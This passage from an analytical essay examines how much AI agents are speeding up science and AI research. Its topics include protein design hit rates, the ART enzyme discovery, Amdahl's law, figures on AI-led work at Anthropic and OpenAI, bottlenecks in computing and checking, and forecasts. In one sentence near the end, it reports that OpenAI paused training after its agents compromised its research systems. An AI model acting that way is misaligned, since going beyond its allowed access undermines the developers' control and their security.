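Finding a new use for an old drug suits a system that has read widely, and the drug's known safety record can save years. But both drug projects rest on tests in cells, and many of the 90 per cent also did well in such tests. Ripasudil makes retinal cells clear more debris, but how this relates to a patient's eyesight is unknown.

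### Designing proteins

Protein design has the clearest count of trials and successes. In an experiment Anthropic announced in August, Claude designed minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Diario TI's *Claude dirige campañas de diseño proteico con herramientas abiertas* reports that 354 of 1,320 designs (27 per cent) bound their targets, and that at least one design worked for 14 of the 15 targets.

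People chose the targets, wrote the protocol, and supplied specialised programs for designing proteins and predicting their structure. Claude researched each target, chose where on it a protein should attach, ran the programs and selected the designs without human intervention. Two outside companies made and measured the proteins without knowing which model had designed them or how Claude had ranked them. When each model handled many targets in one session, Opus 4.8 had a hit rate of 22.6 per cent and an early version of Mythos had 26.7 per cent. Mythos reached 35.1 per cent with one target per session.

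The failures were concentrated in a few targets. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein met the criteria, and two other targets had only three hits and one hit respectively. If every design had an independent 27 per cent chance of success, the probability of 90 failures in a row would be less than one in a trillion. The designs for maltose-binding protein must have shared a fault, or the target must be unusually hard. Another 90 designs made in the same way would probably have failed too, and the computer's scores had been of little use in predicting the failures.

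No human experts worked on the same targets with the same tools and budget, so the experiment doesn't show whether Claude is better than human experts. Anthropic compared the results with earlier design competitions, but Claude had access to the results of four of the six. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports a limit of $10,000 per target on computing costs, more than most protein designers can afford. An internal model has since made more than 30 of the programs about four times faster on average, which lowers the cost of a design but not the cost of making and testing the protein.

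OpenAI reported in November that about 11 per cent of the proteins designed with its GPT-6 models bound their targets. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since a hit rate depends on the targets and on what counts as binding. Either one would be remarkable for a screen of random molecules. But binding is only the first of many tests, and the Claude experiment did not examine whether the proteins do anything useful once bound.

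### The finding from 950 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. Its scientists had asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Some bacteria use these enzymes to defend themselves against viruses, and laboratories use them routinely.

*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, examining more than 200,000 enzymes, picking out about 3,500 candidates and writing detailed reports on 20. While reading raw DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, one agent noticed a sequence that repeated at regular intervals beside the gene for one of the enzymes. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

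Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call the new family ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Each system has a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a row of units about 200 DNA letters long. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Laboratory tests showed that the virus copies these units into separate pieces of RNA while infecting a bacterium.

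The method is relevant to the problem of answers missing from the list. An ordinary program sorts sequences by features its programmers chose in advance, so it misses anything they didn't think of. The agent hadn't been told to look for repeats. It noticed something odd and followed it up, which is how Yoon and colleagues say many earlier discoveries in these databases began. The agents could do this 200,000 times because reading a database needs no bench work.

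How much of the finding is new is disputed. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 paper had already described one of the enzymes and the stretch of DNA next to it, but not the whole system. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, says his group had studied the same systems for four years without publishing. He had also shared drafts and analyses with Claude. In Zimmer's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, Anthropic replies that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no published description of the system.

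Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, he says he thinks it more likely that people gave the search more direction than the announcement suggests. Zimmer reports that the scientists supplied five example enzymes and did not describe their exact prompts. Publishing the prompts and the full records of the run would help settle the question. If the two groups reached the finding independently, Mestre's work makes it more likely to be correct but less novel.

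Human judgement played a part throughout. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that the scientists gave "only high-level direction", but they chose the family of enzymes, judged the agents' reports and did the laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. He thinks agents are well suited to such searches because they can follow "a very large number of unproductive paths rapidly", as long as experts direct them.

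### How far the results are from use

None of these results is yet a breakthrough. Each has passed an early test and needs a much slower one:

| Result | What experiments have shown | What a patient or product would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ripasudil for macular degeneration (Robin) | Retinal cells in a dish clear more debris | A clinical trial showing that it protects eyesight |
| Leukaemia drugs (Co-Scientist) | Some slow the growth of cancer cells in a dish | Animal studies, then trials in patients |
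| Minibinders (Claude and GPT-6) | Some designs attach to their targets | Proof of a useful effect, then of stability and safety in the body |
| ART (950 Claude agents) | The virus makes separate RNAs from the repeats | Its function, then evidence that people can reprogram it for use in human cells |

Ripasudil is probably the closest to patients, because doctors already use it. ART is the furthest away but could matter most. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the finding preliminary and says it "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism". No experiment has yet shown that ART edits anything. CRISPR also began as an unexplained row of repeats, which Japanese researchers noticed in 1987. Researchers didn't show that it protects bacteria from viruses until 2007, or turn it into a programmable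 tool until 2012. Most odd patterns in DNA never lead to such a tool, so ART's resemblance to early CRISPR justifies more experiments but not much confidence.

AI has already produced one clear breakthrough in laboratory science. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, changed how biologists work and won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold was developed by people, not by agents trying one hypothesis after another. Its developers also had two advantages that most of biology lacks: decades of carefully measured protein structures to learn from, and new structures to check each prediction against.

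This suggests that agents could use past failures to check how well tests predict drugs' effects in people. Scannell and Bosley think a shortage of valid tests may be the main limit on drug research. A company that pays for a better test often can't keep the benefit to itself, because competitors learn which target worked as soon as it publishes clinical results. Academics get little credit for checking whether mice with a disease respond to drugs as people with it do. Agents could do much of the reading and analysis for these checks, and the thousands of drugs that worked in animals but failed in people are the evidence they would need.

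These records also have selective labels, because companies rarely give people a drug that failed in mice. To find the good drugs that a mouse test rejects, someone would have to further test a few of the rejected compounds that are safe enough, in human tissue or in people.

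## How fast automated science could progress

Even if AI agents can make breakthroughs, the pace of science depends on how much of the work they speed up and how long the rest takes. For example, a clinical trial takes years no matter how quickly an agent picked the compound.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the American computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the parts of a calculation that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose agents do a share p of a project s times faster, and people do the rest at the old speed. If the project used to take 1 unit of time, it now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so

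speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents do 70 per cent of the work a hundred times faster, the project takes 0.30 + 0.007 = 0.307 of its original time, a speedup of about 3.3. A ten-week project then takes just over three weeks, including about half a day for the agents' part.

| Share of the work that agents speed up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
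| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once agents do 70 per cent of the work a hundred times faster, making them even faster adds almost nothing to the overall speedup, whereas extending their share to 90 per cent nearly triples it.

Google's Co-Scientist proposed the same explanation of how DNA spreads between bacteria that a team at Imperial College London had reached but not yet published. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) recounts that the team had spent most of a decade on the question, and that Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first within two days. Starting with that explanation would have saved the team years, but they would still have had to do the experiments that showed it was right.

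### When the formula misleads

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job done in fixed steps, but researchers can change the steps. Suppose the ten-week project consists of seven weeks of coding and running experiments, two of debating which ones are worth running, and one of checking. Once experiments are a hundred times faster, the team could skip the debate and run ten times as many. The experiments would take 0.7 weeks and the checking 1 week, so the project would be 5.9 times faster, well above the limit of 3.3 that applies if the steps stay the same. This works only if the extra experiments find what the debate would have found and the team has the computing power to run them.

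Researchers can also use the time they save to take on a bigger job. The American computer scientist John Gustafson made this point about processors in 1988. Agents that are a hundred times faster can do 700 weeks of work in seven weeks. The benefit depends on the economics of search, since a hundredfold increase in trials can improve the best result enormously or hardly at all.

The share p can also grow as developers automate steps that used to be slow. A forecast that holds p at 70 per cent will be too low if p reaches 90 per cent a year later.

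But the formula can also be too optimistic, because fast steps can create more work for the slow ones. If the agents return five times as many results and each takes as long to check as before, the week of checking becomes five weeks. With the two weeks of debate restored, the project takes 7.07 weeks and is only 1.4 times faster, although it produces more results. Anthropic describes a similar problem in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), where it says its engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

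### How much of the work AI does

AI companies are the best place to measure these shares, because they do most of their research on computers and use the strongest models. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

According to the data-visualisation group Globaia, Anthropic divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated each one every month from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full automation). Claude "leads" a task if it takes a high-level request and does most of the work, and a person approves the result. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work in August. Soni writes in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that it did none of the work fully autonomously.

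Models based on Claude produced the ratings. These matched staff ratings exactly 59 per cent of the time and came within one level 97 per cent of the time, while two members of staff matched each other exactly only 35 per cent of the time. The models' ratings are therefore about as good as people's. But collaborating and leading are only one level apart, so a small change in how strictly the models apply the scale could change the 26 per cent figure substantially. The rise from 1 per cent in March to 3, 12, 14, 22 and then 26 per cent is probably too large and steady to be an artefact.

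The figure does not measure speedup. If the tasks that Claude led had once taken 26 per cent of everyone's time and now took none, the work as a whole would be only 1.35 times faster (1/0.74). Any larger gain has to come from the tasks that people and Claude do together.

The scale comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI and has published its own ratings of more than sixty research tasks, which it describes as best guesses. It rates writing code and launching training runs as already led by AI. Choosing what to work on and dividing up computing power are still at level 1, where people make the decisions with AI helping them think.

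### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly predicted in October 2025 that by September 2026 the company would have an AI assistant able to do research at the level of an intern, with a more capable AI researcher to follow by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the company had met the first target by its own measurements. It defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure counts the hours agents run, so it doesn't mean that each researcher has become four times as productive.

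Over six months, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning. The target seems to have been a fair description of what OpenAI built, since an intern also needs supervision, but OpenAI both defined the target and measured the results.

### From more code to more research

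Anthropic's figures on code look much more dramatic. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its main codebase. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), reporting on a securities filing, puts the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times, though code may not have been counted in exactly the same way for both figures.

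Anthropic concedes that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR with which some others there disagree, tried to work out the true gain. The model divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, and assumes that each took half of the time before AI. If AI speeds up only the coding, the simplest version gives

gain in output = 8^0.5 = 2.8

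This version assumes that the two kinds of work can partly replace each other, as when a researcher runs a quick test instead of thinking through what would happen. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, researchers need coding and other work in fixed proportions, and the model becomes Amdahl's law. Output and the useful code that goes with it could then at most double, so Kwa concludes that an eightfold rise rules out σ = 0.

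That inference holds only if the extra code is useful. When code takes almost no effort to produce, researchers may request a lot of it that adds little, and Kwa gives this as one of the main reasons the true gain could be below 2. For example, staff at METR now generate web interfaces and diagrams that they would never have written by hand.

Kwa's estimate hardly depends on σ, but only because of a coincidence in the mathematics when code rises about eightfold. With a 45-fold rise, the same equations give a very wide range:

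| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Gain in output if code rises 8-fold | Gain in output if code rises 45-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 12.2 |

The newer figure is more impressive but says less about research, because nobody knows which row applies.

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are not much more reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. In an early-2025 experiment by METR, programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them down by about as much. In May 2026 METR judged that an earlier survey in Anthropic's risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

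### From more research to faster progress

A more productive researcher doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

speed of progress = (gain in research labour)^0.55 × (growth in computing)^0.45

With the same computing power, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. This may explain how Anthropic's researchers could be more than twice as productive without doubling the company's progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic still did not believe AI had made its research twice as fast.

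Between August and October 2026, METR tried to measure progress directly by studying internal data, the scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff at Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR added other companies' models, the ratio fell to 1.4.

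METR judged overall that the speed of progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speedup. From these estimates, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculates that AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

This is the most useful estimate available, because it measures the models the research produces instead of the effort put into it. It is much lower than the code figures suggest. Applying Greenblatt's formula to the last column of the table implies that AI made progress 2 to 4 times as fast. Some of the difference may be due to delay, since code written in September can't improve a model released in June. Much of the extra code probably also contributes little.

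Outsiders can't properly check METR's work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers speed up.

### If agents can code but lack taste

Forecasters disagree less about whether agents will automate coding than about what happens next. The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, treats coding and research taste separately. In simplified form, its model is

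research progress = taste × experiments

Taste here means how much a research team learns from each experiment, which depends on choosing good ones and interpreting them well. The number of experiments depends on coding labour, L, and computing power, C. An illustrative version, in which both start at 1, is

experiments = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/C)

If agents increase coding (L) a hundredfold and computing power (C) stays at 1, the team can run 1.98 times as many experiments. Unlimited coding would raise that to 2 times. Amdahl's law applies again, because computing power limits the speedup. Doubling computing power would raise the limit to 4 times, and doubling taste would double progress with the same computing power.

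If agents automate the execution of research but not research taste, the model implies that research would jump in speed and that growth would then depend mainly on computing power. A better coding agent would add almost nothing once coding was no longer scarce. Each advance also tends to take more research than the last, so progress would slow again unless computing power kept growing.

Automating taste has a different effect because improvements in taste can compound. A model with better taste chooses better experiments, which lead to a model with still better taste. This loop speeds up or dies out depending on whether taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find.

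On 10 November 2026 the group's six forecasters put METR's findings into their model. All six now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system that can do all of an AI company's coding and matches the taste of its best people. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will at least match the best human experts at almost every cognitive task before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down. Three months earlier, the most bullish forecaster had given less than a 4 per cent chance of progress as fast as METR found.

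The forecasters' conclusion depends on both the measured speed and whether each gain speeds up the next. If progress has made a single jump and stays at twice its old pace, 2027 will bring roughly two years' worth of progress at the old pace. If each gain does speed up the next, the model gives four to five years' worth, with a small chance of much more. Writers at the newsletter Scheme point out that METR's data fit both cases equally well. The forecasters call their analysis highly preliminary.

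Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good taste. New designs on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people spend most of their time setting directions, which is only a few per cent of the work, each person can steer far more research. This argument supports a large speedup, but not a compounding one. If setting directions were 5 per cent of the original work and got no faster, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to a factor of 20.

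Some evidence suggests that taste is improving too. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong rather than a mistake, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. An agent that made every decision would therefore have improved on the bad choices but replaced many good ones with worse ones.

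### Computing power as the limit

Computing power could be the main limit on automated research. A machine-learning experiment occupies a chip for minutes or months, and an agent that thinks of a hundred experiments can't run them all on the chips needed for one. The most important experiments are often the biggest, because the value of some ideas is apparent only in large models. Agents also need chips to run. By August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

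OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear, and there are signs in its records that chips may already be scarce. In August the company restricted work on Astra, its strongest model, for security reasons. The following week, the computing power allocated to models of that class in one kind of training fell by 59 per cent, but work on other models expanded and used about 85 per cent of what had been freed. This would be expected if researchers had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on.

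One reply is that the supply of chips is growing quickly. Kwa estimates that computing power is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, this speeds up progress by a factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.6, even without help from agents. If computing power grew eightfold in two years and labour became 3.5 times as productive, progress would be about five times as fast.

Agents can also get more out of each chip. Anthropic asks every new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against treating these speedups as savings on real training runs, where engineers have already removed most of the waste. Choosing better experiments has the same effect as buying more chips.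 On the scored tasks in *TasteVal*, Opus 5.5 already used computing time more efficiently than human experts.

The speed of automated science depends heavily on how far labour can replace computing. Under Greenblatt's formula, a hundredfold gain in labour makes progress 12.6 times as fast without new chips, while the illustrative formula in the previous part gives less than a factor of 2. The formulas differ only in how easily one input can replace the other. Kwa's argument against a strict bottleneck concerns coding and other human work, so it doesn't settle which formula is closer. OpenAI's researchers are each running more experiments than ever before, but they also have far more computing than in 2025, so the increase doesn't show how much is due to labour and how much to computing.

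METR saw no clear bottleneck in computing, algorithms or data at Anthropic for the next 12 months, though it changed its view several times during the study and acknowledges that it may have missed something. Limited computing power will probably slow progress rather than stop it over the next year or so, but nobody has tested what happens when labour grows a hundredfold without a matching increase in computing power.

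### Checking as the limit

Outside AI companies, checking whether a result is right is often the slowest step. Google DeepMind argues that agents can now produce many ideas cheaply, but that testing them is still slow and expensive, and that this gap is widening in most fields. Automated laboratories should help, but they suit only some kinds of research, cost a lot to build and can't make cells grow faster. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a network of them, far less than AI companies spend on chips.

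Theoretical computer science should be one of the easiest fields to speed up, because its results are proofs and need no laboratory. Even there, people are struggling to keep up. STOC, one of its leading conferences, used to receive about 800 submissions, but the public list for the 2027 conference, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 in November 2026. Enough reviewers to give 800 papers three reviews each could give 1,665 papers only 1.4 each.

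The rise came despite rules meant to limit it. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee explains that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limited authors to five submissions, made the submissions public under their authors' names, and required a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The list shows how much more there is to check, but not how many of the extra papers are any good or how much knowledge has grown.

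Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on the mathematical agent Aletheia, calls the same problem in mathematics "proof indigestion". He thinks automated verification has to become standard.

Automated checking is harder without proofs. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code. When the company examined past failures of claude.ai, it found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the review is useful, but it isn't enough on its own.

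These limits also explain why AI research could speed up much more than the rest of science. Anthropic expects a system that could automate AI research to have skills useful in other fields, but accepts that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, including 7 years of trials in people. If agents made everything before the trials instant, development would be 1.7 times faster.

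### Two views of what comes next

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientists behind the shadow evaluations, write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they doubt any of this will lead to explosive progress. They expect quick gains where success is easy to verify, such as in making existing models cheaper and faster to run. But they don't expect these gains to produce AI systems that improve themselves in all areas, because open-ended research needs judgement that agents lack.

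Kapoor and Narayanan also expect new bottlenecks to appear as old ones disappear. Few people realised how important good practice environments would be for training agents until developers began to train models in them. The energy supply of data centres became a concern only once companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them. If many bottlenecks remain, they write, even a hundredfold speedup of the parts that suit AI would make overall progress only slightly faster.

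By Amdahl's law, that is true if those parts are a small share of the work. If they make up 30 per cent of it, the overall speedup is 1.4 times, but at 90 per cent it is 9.2 times. The disagreement with the AI Futures Project is mostly about how large the share will become and how soon. Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim to know. They say that agents' weakness at open-ended research may not matter for AI progress, and that the returns will be dramatic if the bottlenecks are easy to remove.

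A doubling of the pace fits both views. Other observations would fit one much better than the other:

| Observation | If each gain speeds up the next | If hard bottlenecks remain |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress at Anthropic, about twice the old rate in October 2026 | Keeps rising through 2027 | Levels off, or rises only as fast as computing |
| AI's part in choosing what to work on, level 1 of 5 on Epoch AI's scale | Climbs within a year or two of coding | Stays low while coding approaches 5 |
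| Open-ended projects like the shadow evaluations | New models soon produce papers that experts accept | New models write better code but still give up on good ideas |
| Tasks without a score | Speed up nearly as much as scored tasks | Fall further behind scored tasks |

The second and third rows are the most informative because they test taste directly. Some of the evidence should arrive within months, since Anthropic plans to keep publishing its shares of AI-led work, and Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat their evaluations with new models. The first row is easier to misread, because the pace could level off if companies slow down for safety reasons, even if the technology has not reached a bottleneck. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents compromised its research systems, and companies may slow down for longer if their models become more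 dangerous.
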